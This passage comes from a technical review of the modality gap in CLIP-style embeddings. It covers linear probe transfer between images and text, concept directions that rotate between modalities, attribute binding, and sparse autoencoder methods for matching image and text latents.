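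The transfer experiments used CLIP embeddings of 118,000 COCO pairs for training and 5,000 for testing. The probes predicted which of 80 kinds of object were present. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the 80 kinds. F1 penalizes both missed objects and false alarms.

| Trained on | Tested on | Original embeddings | Means subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Images | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| Images | Text | 54.3 | 61.7 |
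| Text | Text | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Text | Images | 48.3 | 47.7 |

For probes trained on images, centring recovered about half of the loss in transfer. A constant offset can't explain the rest, because centring removes it. Missing information in the captions can't explain it either, because probes trained on text did nearly five points better on the same captions. The image probes must have learned somewhat different directions from the best ones for text.

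Probes trained on text lost far more performance on images. Centring reduced their loss on images from 0.157 to 0.066 but did not improve their average F1 score, which suggests that it corrected the probabilities without improving the directions. The captions may also have taught the probes something different, because the labels come from the images and a caption often leaves out an object that is present.

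Zhang and colleagues also report that the image and text versions of a pair got the same prediction 96% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the 80 objects are absent from any one image. Even a randomly initialised probe gave matching predictions 86% of the time.

Centring mattered much less on ImageNet, where probes trained on images classified 85.2% of the texts correctly without it and 87.5% with it. The calculation above predicts a small effect because ImageNet's classes are equally common and need similar intercepts, whereas the rare objects in COCO need strongly negative ones. Probes trained on text scored 99.7% on text but only 49.5% on images, or 50.5% with centring. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the lack of variety in the texts.

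They then used transfer to predict where an image classifier would fail, using text in place of test images. One classifier distinguished waterbirds from landbirds and was trained on photos where the background usually indicated the answer. Its predicted accuracy for waterbirds on land was 33%, and its accuracy on real images was 32%. Transfer was less reliable for a classifier of simple shapes trained only on orange triangles and green squares. The predicted accuracy was 50% for pink triangles, compared with 99% on images, and 30% for orange squares, compared with 3%. Both errors are shifts toward "square", which a constant offset could cause. But the predicted accuracy for green triangles was 16%, compared with 6% on images, which is a shift toward "triangle". A single offset is therefore unlikely to explain all three errors, and colour and shape may have different relative strengths or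 directions in the two modalities.

### Concepts with their own directions in each modality

The sampled embeddings of Lee and colleagues are $x = \Phi z$ for images and $y = \Psi z$ for text, where $z$ lists the concept strengths and the columns of the two matrices are the image directions $\phi_i$ and the text directions $\psi_i$. Averaging over all pairs gives the gap vector:

$$g = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[z_i]\,(\phi_i - \psi_i).$$

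If every concept has the same direction in both modalities, $g$ is zero. A gap in this model therefore implies that some concepts have different directions in images and text, or that some occur in only one modality and have a zero direction in the other. Directions can also differ when there is no gap. Suppose two concepts have the same average strength and swap directions, so that "car" in images has the direction of "tree" in text and vice versa. The two differences cancel and the centroid distance is zero, but a car probe trained on images would detect trees in captions.

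How large a gap the rotations create depends on whether the differences $\phi_i - \psi_i$ point the same way. In a model with 1,000 concepts, each active in 1% of pairs with a strength drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average strength $\mathbb{E}[z_i]$ is 0.01 and the average squared strength is 0.02. If $\phi_i\cdot\psi_i = 0.5$ for every concept, each difference has length 1.

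If all these differences point in the same direction, the centroid distance is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Every image direction has a component of 0.5 along that common direction, which raises the mean squared length of the embeddings from 20 to about 45, assuming the concepts are otherwise perpendicular. The typical length of an embedding is then about 6.7, so the ratio of centroid distance to typical length is about 1.5. If the differences are perpendicular to one another, the centroid distance is $0.01\sqrt{1000} = 0.32$ and the typical length is 4.5, so the ratio is about 0.07.

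Centroid distance is a poor guide to how far concepts have rotated. In both versions, the image and text directions of every concept are 60 degrees apart, yet one gap is about 21 times as large as the other. CLIP's embeddings have length one, so its centroid distance of 0.82 is comparable with these ratios. The toy model reaches 0.82 if each difference has a cosine of 0.40 with a common direction.

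Subtracting the means removes $g$ in both versions but doesn't change the cosines between $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$. A probe that reads a concept along $\phi_i$ then responds only half as strongly to the same concept in text. Suppose the object's presence adds 6 to the score of the rare-object probe on images. With the intercept of −3, this gives a probability of 0.95. On text it adds only 3, so the probability is 0.5 even if the intercept transfers perfectly.

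A gap made of rotated concepts also varies somewhat from image to image, unlike a constant offset. When all the differences point the same way, an image's coordinate along the gap is half the sum of its concept strengths, which averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2.2. Images that contain more concepts therefore lie farther from the captions. Rescaling the embeddings to length one removes much of this variation, so the two kinds of gap can look similar in measurements of CLIP.

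In an appendix, Lee and colleagues prove that a modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept. They define the gap as an average cosine below 1 between true partners, which is stricter than a centroid distance of zero. The proof takes one step: if all the directions agree, then $\Phi = \Psi$, every image coincides with its caption, and every cosine is 1. The result relies on the absence of any other term in the model. Adding a constant vector to all the images would create a gap by either measure without rotating a single concept. (One could count the constant as a concept that is always active, but the model assumes that concepts are rarely active.)

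In the appendix, Lee and colleagues also suggest a possible reason why some concepts rotate more than others. Contrastive training raises the average similarity of true pairs, and when concepts are rare, concept $i$ contributes to that average approximately in proportion to $\phi_i\cdot\psi_i$ times its average squared strength. Frequent concepts may therefore align first, while rarer ones may remain less aligned when data or model capacity is limited. They don't test this explanation by training an encoder.

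### Estimated directions in trained models

Lee and colleagues estimated concept directions in trained models by training one sparse autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. They took the learned directions of the first as estimates of $\phi_i$ and those of the second as estimates of $\psi_i$. They then looked for latents in the two autoencoders that tended to be active on the same image–caption pairs. For each combination of latents, they computed the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the two directions.

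In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, pairs of image and text latents with a higher correlation tended to have smaller cosine distances. But even for pairs with a correlation above 0.8, the distances were centred clearly above zero. Larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern. In one example, an image latent and a text latent that both responded to baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42.

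A second test used labels instead of correlations. For each of 65 COCO object categories with at least 50 images and 50 captions, the test paired the image latent that best distinguished images containing the object with the text latent that best distinguished captions mentioning it. The mean cosine distance between the two directions in a pair was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees.

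An offset is unlikely to account for much of this, because the autoencoders have bias terms that can absorb it. Without those terms, the active latents would together have to supply the offset. Even then, with eight equally strong, perpendicular latents active at a time, as in the correlation measurements, and $\gamma = 0.41$, the offset would add only about 0.05 to the cosine distance between matching directions.

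Estimation error is a more serious limit. Lee and colleagues trained two autoencoders per modality with different random seeds and compared pairs of latents with a correlation of at least 0.6. The mean cosine distance was 0.168 between the two image autoencoders, 0.170 between the two text autoencoders, and 0.560 across modalities. If the errors of different autoencoders are independent, they can be corrected for by dividing the cross-modal cosine of 0.44 by the within-modality cosine of 0.83, which gives a cosine of 0.53, or a distance of 0.47. This correction would not remove errors that every seed repeats.

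The mean distance also varied with how stable the latents were across seeds. It was 0.34 for pairs in which both latents ranked in the top 10% for stability, and 0.27, about half the overall figure, for pairs in which both ranked in the top 5%. These pairs made up only 8.4% and 4.2% of the total. Stable latents may have more accurate directions, in which case the true rotations are smaller than the overall figure of 0.5 suggests. They may also represent common concepts, which contrastive training could have aligned better. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

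Two matched latents also may not represent the same concept. When Lee and colleagues matched all the latents one to one by their correlations, the image and text latents chosen for a category were paired with each other in only 29 of the 65 categories. An image latent for trains, for example, might also respond to tracks and platforms, while the text latent responds mainly to the word. Some of the 0.511 may therefore reflect different concepts rather than one concept with two directions. There is good evidence for some rotation, but the amount is uncertain.

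### Which colour belongs to which object

*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) uses synthetic scenes to study attribute binding, meaning which attribute goes with which object. An image of an orange square and a blue triangle should match "an orange square and a blue triangle" better than "a blue square and an orange triangle". Both captions have the same offset, so it cancels when CLIP compares them and cannot affect which one matches better.

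They tested pretrained CLIP on three datasets. CLEVR contains coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, while PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE contain animals with unusual colours or textures. In PUG:SPAR, an animal's attribute depends on whether it stands on the left or right, so they made PUG:SPARE to remove that shortcut. For each object, they trained one linear probe on images and another on text to predict its attribute. No combination of two objects and their attributes appeared in both the training and test data.

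| | CLEVR | PUG:SPAR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image probe | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| Text probe | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Choosing between correct and swapped caption | 58% | 53% | 50% |
| Same choice after a linear map on text | 95% | 97% | 94% |

The probes recover the binding almost perfectly in each modality, but the cosine between image and caption barely reflects it. Guessing gives 50% in the last two rows. For the probes, Koishigarina and colleagues give a chance level of 12% on CLEVR, which has eight colours. A stricter baseline is a probe that detects which colours are present but not which object each belongs to, which would be right about 56% of the time.

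They also trained encoders to identify attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 66% on images and 85% on text, so some binding information remains even in encoders whose training did not require it. Because this control score is lower for images, the image result is more convincing than the text result.

A search task supports the image result. Each picture showed green spheres and red cubes, and half also contained one red sphere. Adding one object barely changes the colour and shape counts, yet a linear probe on the image embeddings detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. Choosing between two captions by cosine similarity was no more accurate than chance.

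Images and captions may encode the same information along different directions, which can explain why probes can read it in both modalities even though it doesn't affect their similarity. Suppose an image embedding contains a part $\phi$ that encodes "orange square, blue triangle", and the embedding of the matching caption contains a part $\psi$ that encodes the same thing but is perpendicular to every such part in images. A probe on images can read $\phi$ and a probe on text can read $\psi$, but the correct binding contributes zero to the dot product between image and caption, and so does the swapped binding, "blue square, orange triangle". A linear map that turns $\psi$ toward $\phi$ would make the two contributions differ again.

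Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a map. They multiplied each text embedding by a matrix, initialized to the identity, and trained only this matrix with CLIP's contrastive loss. They added captions with swapped attributes as extra wrong answers. Without the swapped captions, the larger CLIP model did nearly as well, with accuracies of 95%, 97% and 90%. The ordinary loss is therefore enough to align the bindings on these simple datasets. Training on web captions probably does little to align them, because a model can usually find the right caption from the objects and attributes alone.

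After the mapping, the cosine similarity between the weights of the image and text probes rose from 0.20 to 0.75 on CLEVR, from 0.18 to 0.78 on PUG:SPAR and from 0.09 to 0.65 on PUG:SPARE. These figures are consistent with a rotation of concepts but don't measure it directly, because a probe's weights also depend on which other features it must filter out. The weights can therefore differ between modalities even when the concept direction is the same.

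The linear map does not always shrink the modality gap. The centroid distance fell on COCO and both animal datasets but rose slightly on CLEVR, where caption-choice accuracy improved from 58% to 95%. Small changes in distance are hard to interpret because the matrix can stretch the text embeddings as well as rotate them. Still, the CLEVR result shows that bindings can align without any reduction in centroid distance.

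The map reached only 1.3% accuracy on an earlier CLEVR-based test when the training data left out certain pairings of a colour and a shape. It therefore seems to learn how to align the pairings it was trained on, not a general rule for binding. A version trained on COCO also reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%. The same map applies to all concepts, so changing the text space to align bindings can worsen the alignment of other concepts.

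### Probes on planted concepts

Very few studies, if any, train a small CLIP on data with planted concepts and then test directly whether probes transfer between its encoders. The transfer experiments on COCO and the binding experiments used pretrained CLIP, whose true concept directions are unknown. Lee and colleagues know the true directions in their sampled data, but those directions did not come from contrastive training. Mager and colleagues trained small encoders and fitted probes to them, but used no captions.

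The MAD digits of Schrodi and colleagues would suit a test of whether the gap is only an offset, because every image has known attributes and the captions can name all of them. One could train the same encoders at several fixed temperatures, which changes the gap without changing the data, and estimate each attribute's image and text directions by differences of means. If the gap is only an offset, the cosine between an attribute's image and text directions should stay close to 1 at every temperature, and subtracting each modality's mean should fully restore the accuracy of a probe transferred from one modality to the other. If low temperatures also rotate the concept directions, the cosine should fall as the gap grows, and subtracting the means should restore only part of the accuracy.

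## How the gap affects matching features with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often give one concept separate latents for images and text, which is called modality split. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on four models, including CLIP and SigLIP, and found that almost every latent was active almost exclusively for one modality. With such an SAE, researchers must work out which image and text latents represent the same concept before they can compare a photo with a caption latent by latent, or use a latent found in text to edit an image.

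A constant offset alone can cause some of this split. An SAE with one bias vector for both modalities can't cancel an offset of $+\gamma$ in images and $-\gamma$ in text. It could use one latent for each offset and share all the others. It could also spread the offset over the concept latents, which takes one fewer active latent per embedding but requires an image version and a text version of every concept. The two versions would still point in nearly the same direction. Splitting helps much more when the concepts' own directions differ between images and text, as in the model $x = \Phi z$, $y = \Psi z$.

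### Why a concept gets two latents

Lee and colleagues prove this for a simplified SAE in which only the largest activation survives and every learned direction has length one. They also let concepts become so rare that an embedding almost never contains more than one. A photo of a dog is then $z\phi$ and its caption is $z\psi$, where $z$ is the strength of the concept. A latent with direction $w$ reconstructs the photo as $z(w\cdot\phi)w$, which leaves a squared error of

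$$z^2\big(1-(w\cdot\phi)^2\big).$$

The reconstruction error is zero for the image only if $w = \phi$ and for the caption only if $w = \psi$, so reconstructing both perfectly takes two latents unless $\phi = \psi$.

Their Corollary 1 extends this to $n$ concepts. If the SAE has at least $2n$ latents, the dictionary

$$\hat W = [\,\Phi\;\;\Psi\;\;0\,],$$

with its columns in any order, minimises the reconstruction loss to leading order. The loss contains no term that links $\phi_i$ to $\psi_i$, so nothing places the two on the same latent. If they do coincide, one latent is enough, but a duplicate costs nothing either. The reconstruction loss alone then doesn't determine whether the SAE shares a latent or learns two copies.

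Lee and colleagues test the theory on sampled data that is far from meeting its assumption of extreme rarity. A typical image in that data contains about 15 concepts, and only about three images in a million contain exactly one.

### When there are too few latents

Theorem 1 covers SAEs with fewer than $2n$ latents, where some directions have to share. It sorts all the image and text directions into groups $A_1,\dots,A_m$, one for each latent, and chooses the grouping that maximises

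$$\sum_{j}\lambda_{\max}\Big(\sum_{i\in A_j}M_i\Big), \qquad M_i = \mathbb{E}[z_i^2\mid z_i\neq 0]\;\theta_i\theta_i^\top .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is any of the $2n$ directions, and $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, measures how much of a group one direction can capture. The learned direction is the corresponding eigenvector.

For two directions with equal weights and a cosine of $c$, the largest eigenvalue is $1+c$ times the mean squared activation. Two separate latents would capture 2 times the mean squared activation, so merging adds an error of $1-c$ in the same units. Merging the closest directions therefore adds the least error, regardless of what they mean. Suppose "dog" in images has a cosine of 0.5 with "dog" in text but 0.7 with "wolf" in images. Merging the two image directions adds an error of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for merging the two dog directions. An SAE with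 too few latents would then use one latent for both dogs and wolves in images, while still using separate latents for dogs in images and dogs in text.

A large SAE can also have too few usable latents, because often many are dead, meaning that no input activates them. Making an SAE smaller is therefore an unreliable way to get shared latents.

### A penalty on mismatched codes

Two groups of researchers have added a term to the training loss that rewards shared latents. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from what they call the Iso-Energy assumption. A latent for a truly shared concept should have the same mean squared activation in images as in text:

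$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde z_k(x)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde z_k(y)^2\big].$$

In training, they use a stricter condition. For a batch of $b$ pairs, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \frac{\lambda}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\big(\tilde z(x_i),\tilde z(y_i)\big),$$

which rewards each image for activating the same latents as its own caption. Equal mean squares would not be enough for this, since a latent could be equally active in both modalities but on unrelated pairs.

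In Proposition 2, Lee and colleagues work out what such a term does to a single concept whose two directions have a cosine of $\rho = \phi\cdot\psi$. They use the dot product of the two codes instead of their cosine. With two latents, the reconstruction error and the dot product are both zero. With one latent, the best direction lies midway between $\phi$ and $\psi$ and has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with each.

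At $\rho = 0.5$ this cosine is 0.87, and its square is 0.75. The shared latent therefore loses a quarter of the mean squared activation in each modality, 0.5 in total, while the alignment term contributes $-0.75\lambda$. Sharing lowers the loss if $0.75\lambda$ exceeds 0.5, or $\lambda > 0.67$. In general the threshold is

$$\lambda^\star = \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho},$$

and the error in each modality jumps from zero to $(1-\rho)/2$ of the mean squared activation.

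The proposition has no solution in which the latent becomes useless, but with many inputs there is a solution in which it is active on every image and every caption. Such a latent makes all codes more similar, and the penalty never compares an image with a wrong caption. On CLIP embeddings, Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the penalty had almost no effect below $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and always produced such latents above $10^{-3}$. They chose the largest weight that lowered the explained variance by less than 0.05.

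### The group-sparse loss

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, add a different term to the two reconstruction errors:

$$\lambda\sum_{k}\sqrt{\tilde z_k(x)^2+\tilde z_k(y)^2}.$$

If a photo has an activation of 3 on one latent and its caption has an activation of 4 on another, the sum is 7. If both activations are on the same latent, the sum is 5. A random set of latents is also hidden during training, the same set for both members of a pair. When the usual latent for dogs in photos is hidden, a photo may have to use the latent for dogs in captions, which can then adapt to both. Each modality has its own bias vector, so the SAE can absorb a constant offset without using any latents.

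Unlike the Iso-Energy term, this loss also penalises activation, so a high enough weight shuts the latents off. Proposition 1 of Lee and colleagues gives both thresholds, which the table compares with the threshold for the dot-product term. The group-sparse values are in units of $\mathbb{E}[z^2]/\mathbb{E}[z]$.

| Cosine $\rho$ | Dot-product term: latents merge above | Group-sparse: latents merge above | Group-sparse: latents shut off above | Error after merging, per modality |
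|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.22 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 40% |

When the two directions are far apart, only a narrow range of weights merges them without shutting them off.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a dictionary can avoid splitting into image-only and text-only latents. In their Theorem 1, they start with a dictionary of $p$ directions in which images and texts never share a latent. They assume that every embedding is a sum of at most $K$ directions with non-negative weights, and that the two embeddings in each of the $n$ image-text pairs have a cosine above some $c > 0$. Under these assumptions, there is a dictionary of $p+n$ directions in which each embedding needs at most $K+1$ directions and the two codes in every pair have a positive dot product.

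The proof splits one text direction into two parts. If a photo and its caption have a positive cosine, at least one image direction in the photo must have a positive cosine with a text direction in the caption. For the dog directions, again with $\rho = 0.5$, we can write $\psi = 0.5\phi + 0.87e$, where $e$ is perpendicular to $\phi$. If we add $e$ to the dictionary, we can encode the caption with weight 0.5 on the photo's latent and 0.87 on the new latent. Reconstruction stays perfect, and the two codes now have a cosine of 0.5.

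The theorem has two weaknesses. Its construction may add one direction for every training pair, which means millions of extra latents for a dataset of three million captioned images. The guaranteed overlap can also be tiny. With 32 equally strong latents per embedding and a cosine of 0.3 between true partners, the proof guarantees a code cosine of only about 0.0003.

The old direction $\psi$ also stays in the dictionary and still describes the caption with one latent instead of two, so a limit on the number of active latents favours the split. The group-sparse term does little to favour the extension, which lowers the loss only from 2 to 1.98 in the dog example. Merging the two directions lowers it to 1.22 but causes the reconstruction error in the table. The theorem proves that codes can overlap without loss of accuracy, but the training method relies mostly on merging.

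The method improves alignment in practice. Kaushik and colleagues tested the codes by classifying images from captions without using the original CLIP embeddings. On ImageNet, accuracy was 30.3% for a plain SAE, 35.4% with the group-sparse loss, and 37.3% with both that loss and random hiding, compared with 68.6% for CLIP.

They also used the group-sparse and plain SAEs to interpret a linear probe for blonde hair in photos of celebrities. They named each latent after the word or phrase whose text embedding was closest to the latent's direction, then listed the latents that contributed most to the probe. The group-sparse SAE's list was mostly phrases such as "blonde woman", while the plain SAE's list included "cactus" and "heron". A latent that is active only for images can get a wrong name this way even if it responds to the right photos, because its direction may be far from the text direction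 for the same concept.

### Separate SAEs and the Hungarian algorithm

Lee and colleagues avoid the trade-off between alignment and reconstruction by training one SAE on images and another on text, then matching their latents. They compute the correlation between every image latent and every text latent over the training pairs. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation.

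Suppose image latent A has correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 with text latents 1 and 2, while image latent B has correlations of 0.6 and 0.1. Picking the highest correlation first pairs A with 1 and B with 2, for a total of 0.8. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with 2 and B with 1, for a total of 1.2. The matching only renumbers the text latents, so it doesn't change any direction or the reconstruction error. But it gives every live latent a partner, even latents for concepts that exist in only one modality.

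In the first test on sampled embeddings, Lee and colleagues compared a shared SAE of 8,192 latents with two separate SAEs of 4,096 each while varying the cosine distance between paired directions. When the directions were close but not identical, the shared SAE tended to merge them, and it then reconstructed the embeddings and recovered the true directions less accurately than the separate SAEs did. When the directions were identical, the shared SAE had lower errors.

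Corollary 1 does not predict this merging. The shared SAE has 8,192 latents, far more than the 3,072 distinct directions in the data. Dead latents could explain the merging, but so could interference from the other concepts in each embedding. For a concept of strength 1 whose two directions have a cosine of 0.95, the right latent scores only 0.05 higher than the wrong one. The other 15 or so concepts typically shift that difference by about 0.11, so a simple dot product often picks the wrong latent, and having two separate latents helps little.

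The test also provides little evidence about wrong merges. The sampling procedure keeps the cosine between different concepts at or below 0.30 in absolute value. By Theorem 1, a correct merge therefore has the lowest loss whenever the paired directions have a cosine above 0.30. Real embeddings have no such limit, so "dog" may well be closer to "wolf" than to its counterpart in the other modality.

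The second test fixed the cosine distance at 0.5 and varied the weight of each penalty. A higher Iso-Energy weight improved the alignment of the codes but made the learned directions less accurate, as Proposition 2 predicts. A higher group-sparse weight eventually made both worse, consistent with the shut-off in Proposition 1. The matched separate SAEs had lower errors on both measures than the SAEs trained with either penalty.

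### Two tests with identical directions

Dhimoïla and colleagues seem to contradict the result for identical directions. They also used sampled embeddings with known concepts. They scored each SAE by matching its latents to the true concepts and averaging the cosines between their activation patterns, so a perfect match would score 1.

| True directions in images and text | Plain SAE | SAE with Iso-Energy penalty |
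|---|---|---|
| Different | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Practically identical | 0.29 | 0.52 |

When a concept's image and text directions differ, the correct answer in this test is two latents per concept, and the penalty did not produce false matches. When the directions are nearly identical, the plain SAE failed even though it explained at least 99% of the variance. Lee and colleagues' shared SAE did well in that case, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

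| | Lee and colleagues | Dhimoïla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of SAE | Top-K, which keeps the 16 largest activations | Matching pursuit, which adds one latent at a time |
| Single-modality concepts | A third of the concepts in an embedding on average, present at random | Exactly one in every embedding, much stronger than the others |
| Strength of shared concepts when present | Random | Constant |
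| Evidence for success | Accurate reconstruction of embeddings and directions | Activation patterns that match the true ones |

The type of SAE is a likely cause. A Top-K SAE computes all its scores at once. If it has two copies of the same direction, both score highly and may enter the top 16, in which case the reconstruction counts the concept twice. Matching pursuit picks the latent with the highest score, subtracts its contribution and then scores the remainder. Once the first copy's contribution is subtracted, the second scores about zero, so the concept is counted only once. Dhimoïla and colleagues note that matching pursuit may learn duplicates, especially of strong features.

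Their results on CLIP support this. They measured the ratio of image-caption alignment from latents active in both modalities to alignment from single-modality latents. Without a penalty, the ratio was 0.33 for matching pursuit and 1.98 for Top-K. With the penalty, matching pursuit reached 4.23. In larger dictionaries with about 50 active latents, a variant of Top-K reached 2.71 without any penalty, while penalised matching pursuit reached 2.69. The choice of SAE can therefore matter as much as the penalty. Matching pursuit doesn't always cause more splitting, though. Kaushik and colleagues cite earlier work in which it increased the number of shared latents.

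The strong single-modality concepts in the data may also contribute. If true partners have an average cosine of 0.3, roughly CLIP's value on COCO, the one image-only concept makes up 70% of an image's squared length, while each of the 19 shared concepts makes up only 1.6%. Tilting a shared direction slightly towards the image-only or text-only concepts then easily lowers the error, and it gives each modality its own copy of the shared concept. In Lee and colleagues' data, single-modality concepts are no stronger than shared ones, so tilting reduces the error less.

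The aligned SAE's score of 0.52 may be close to the best possible. For every image-only concept, the construction includes one text-only concept, four shared concepts and eight small modality-specific corrections, for a total of 14. In the nearly identical case, the corrections are about a thousand times weaker than the shared concepts, so no SAE could realistically find them. If they count towards the average, an SAE that recovered everything else perfectly would score only about 0.43. Another passage in the paper gives the total as 10, which would raise that score to 0.60.

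Cleanly splitting each shared concept into an image copy and a text copy would not be enough to explain the plain SAE's score of 0.29. A copy that is active only for images has a cosine of 0.71 with a pattern that is equally active in both modalities. With two correct copies of every shared concept, the score would be between 0.34 and 0.48. The plain SAE evidently also failed to find some concepts.

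Lee and colleagues' measures can't detect whether an SAE splits a concept into separate latents for each modality when the directions are identical. Their collapse rate checks whether $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ have the same nearest latent, which is automatically true if $\phi_i = \psi_i$. An SAE with one correct copy of the latent for each modality would also recover the directions accurately. Their shared SAE probably used one latent per concept, because duplicates hurt a Top-K SAE, but these measures don't show this. Training both types of SAE on both datasets and scoring them by activation patterns would settle the question.

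### What could cause the split in CLIP

Each of three possible causes predicts something different about the image latent and text latent for one concept.

| Cause of the split | Cosine between the two directions | Effect of merging them |
|---|---|---|
| The reconstruction loss allows duplicates | Close to 1 | Almost no extra error |
| The latents encode modality-specific content | No true counterpart exists | Merging mixes unrelated content |
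| The concept has different directions | Clearly below 1 | Extra error of about $(1-\rho)/2$ per modality |

The low weight of the Iso-Energy penalty suggests that matching pursuit does create duplicates. Suppose a concept makes up one twentieth of the squared length of a photo and its caption. Merging its two latents raises the total error by $(1-\rho)/20$ and the cosine between the codes by about 1/20, so it lowers the loss only if $1-\rho$ is below $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, this means a cosine above 0.9999. If the training code averages the error over CLIP's 512 coordinates, the limit is about 0.95. So small a weight should merge only near-duplicates, yet it had a large effect. The squared error rose from 0.141 to 0.163 on CLIP and by at most 0.011 on the five other models, so most of the change came cheaply. (The penalty could also have steered early training towards a different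 solution, which this calculation ignores.)

Some latents are active in only one modality because they represent content specific to it. Dhimoïla and colleagues found latents that respond only to badly cropped images or to patterns of names in text. A few single-modality latents are so active that they act like a constant offset, and retrieval mostly still works without them. Most latents were active in both modalities when the penalty was used. Without it, some single-modality latents also carried information about which images and captions match, so modality-specific content can't explain all of them.

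Papadimitriou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from geometry. They score each latent by its average activation on images as a share of the sum of its averages on images and on text, so 1 means images only and 0 means text only. Although most scores were near one extreme, many of the latents' directions were almost perpendicular to the subspace that separates images from text. Those latents must mostly encode something other than modality. To find likely partners, Papadimitriou and colleagues multiply the average product of two latents' activations on true pairs by the cosine between their directions:

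$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde z_i(x)\,\tilde z_j(y)\big]\;\cos(w_i,w_j).$$

The Bridge Score is high only when two latents are active together and point in similar directions. It can link an image latent for dogs to a text latent for dogs without retraining the SAE. But if a concept has different directions in images and text, the cosine factor lowers the scores of the matching latents that are hardest to find. The correlations that Lee and colleagues use don't depend on direction.

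The most active latents are reproducible. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with different random seeds on SigLIP2 embeddings. The average similarity between matched directions was 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most active of the 4,096 latents, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation. They also recovered a similar set of strong image and text latents when they changed the mixture of images and captions in the training data. Random variation therefore can't explain the split between image and text latents, though a systematic bias of the SAE could.

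The best evidence for different directions is still the cosine distance between highly correlated image and text latents. Lee and colleagues measured it with separate SAEs for each modality, so duplicates within a shared SAE can't explain it. All three causes probably operate in CLIP. Different directions are the most convincing explanation for Top-K SAEs, while duplicates matter more for matching pursuit.

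The measured amount of splitting also depends on how one counts shared latents. On COCO, a plain SAE trained by Kaushik and colleagues had 5,364 latents out of 8,192 that were active at least once in each modality, compared with 6,909 for the group-sparse SAE with random hiding. By this measure, a latent that is active for thousands of images and a single caption counts as shared, but the score that Papadimitriou and colleagues use would classify it as an image latent.

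### Retrieval with matched latents

Lee and colleagues used real embeddings to test how well the codes match images with captions. They gave every SAE the same total number of parameters and 32 active latents, and trained it on CLIP embeddings of 2.8 million captioned web images. The first column of results shows the squared reconstruction error on COCO. The next two show how often the correct caption or image came first on COCO, and the last shows classification accuracy on ImageNet.

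| SAE | Error | Image to caption | Caption to image | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, Iso-Energy | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, group-sparse | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Matching more than doubled the retrieval accuracy of the best shared SAE without increasing error. The group-sparse loss was slightly better on ImageNet, but its error was about 17% higher than that of the plain shared SAE. CLIP's own embeddings score about 60% on ImageNet, so all the codes lose much of the information about the match between images and text. The Iso-Energy result isn't a replication of the experiments by Dhimoïla and colleagues, because Lee and colleagues added the penalty to a Top-K SAE.

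Matching helps less in some other settings. With 64 active latents, the group-sparse SAE found the right caption 11.8% of the time and the matched SAEs 11.2%. In a larger OpenCLIP model, the matched SAEs found the right caption slightly more often than the plain shared SAE (27.4% against 26.5%) but did clearly worse on ImageNet (42.4% against 50.9%).

The matched latents also seem to represent the same objects more often. The Hungarian algorithm paired the best image latent with the best text latent in 29 of the 65 COCO categories from the previous section. In a shared SAE, the same latent was best for both modalities in 16 categories, compared with 18 with Iso-Energy and 5 with the group-sparse loss. The group-sparse SAE still beat the plain shared one at retrieval.

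A further test used text latents to edit image embeddings. Each edit started from the text latent most specific to captions mentioning an object, and added the direction of the matched image latent to the embeddings of photos without that object. Searches with the edited embeddings ranked photos of the object higher than searches using the same procedure with any of the shared SAEs. Because the added vector is an image direction, the edit works even if the text direction for the object is different.

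One alternative is to make an image and its caption use the same latents but allow different directions. *SPARC* (2025) does this across several models, including CLIP and the image-only model DINO, by choosing one set of active latents for all the embeddings of an item. DINO and CLIP have different embedding spaces, so a shared latent must have its own direction in each. In a test of locating objects in images from text, overlap between the predicted and true regions was 0.138 for CLIP when images and text used the same set of latents, and 0.102 when each used its own. CLIP's original embeddings scored 0.157.

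One-to-one matching is probably too strict for real concepts. Lee and colleagues also tried a Procrustes rotation, which can map one text latent to a mixture of image latents. In a single run, it found the right caption 25.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the Hungarian algorithm. The word "train" in a caption, for example, may correspond to separate image latents for the engine, the tracks and the platform, which a rotation can combine. However, a text latent then no longer has a single image counterpart, which makes individual concepts harder to interpret.

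## What changes when the gap is removed

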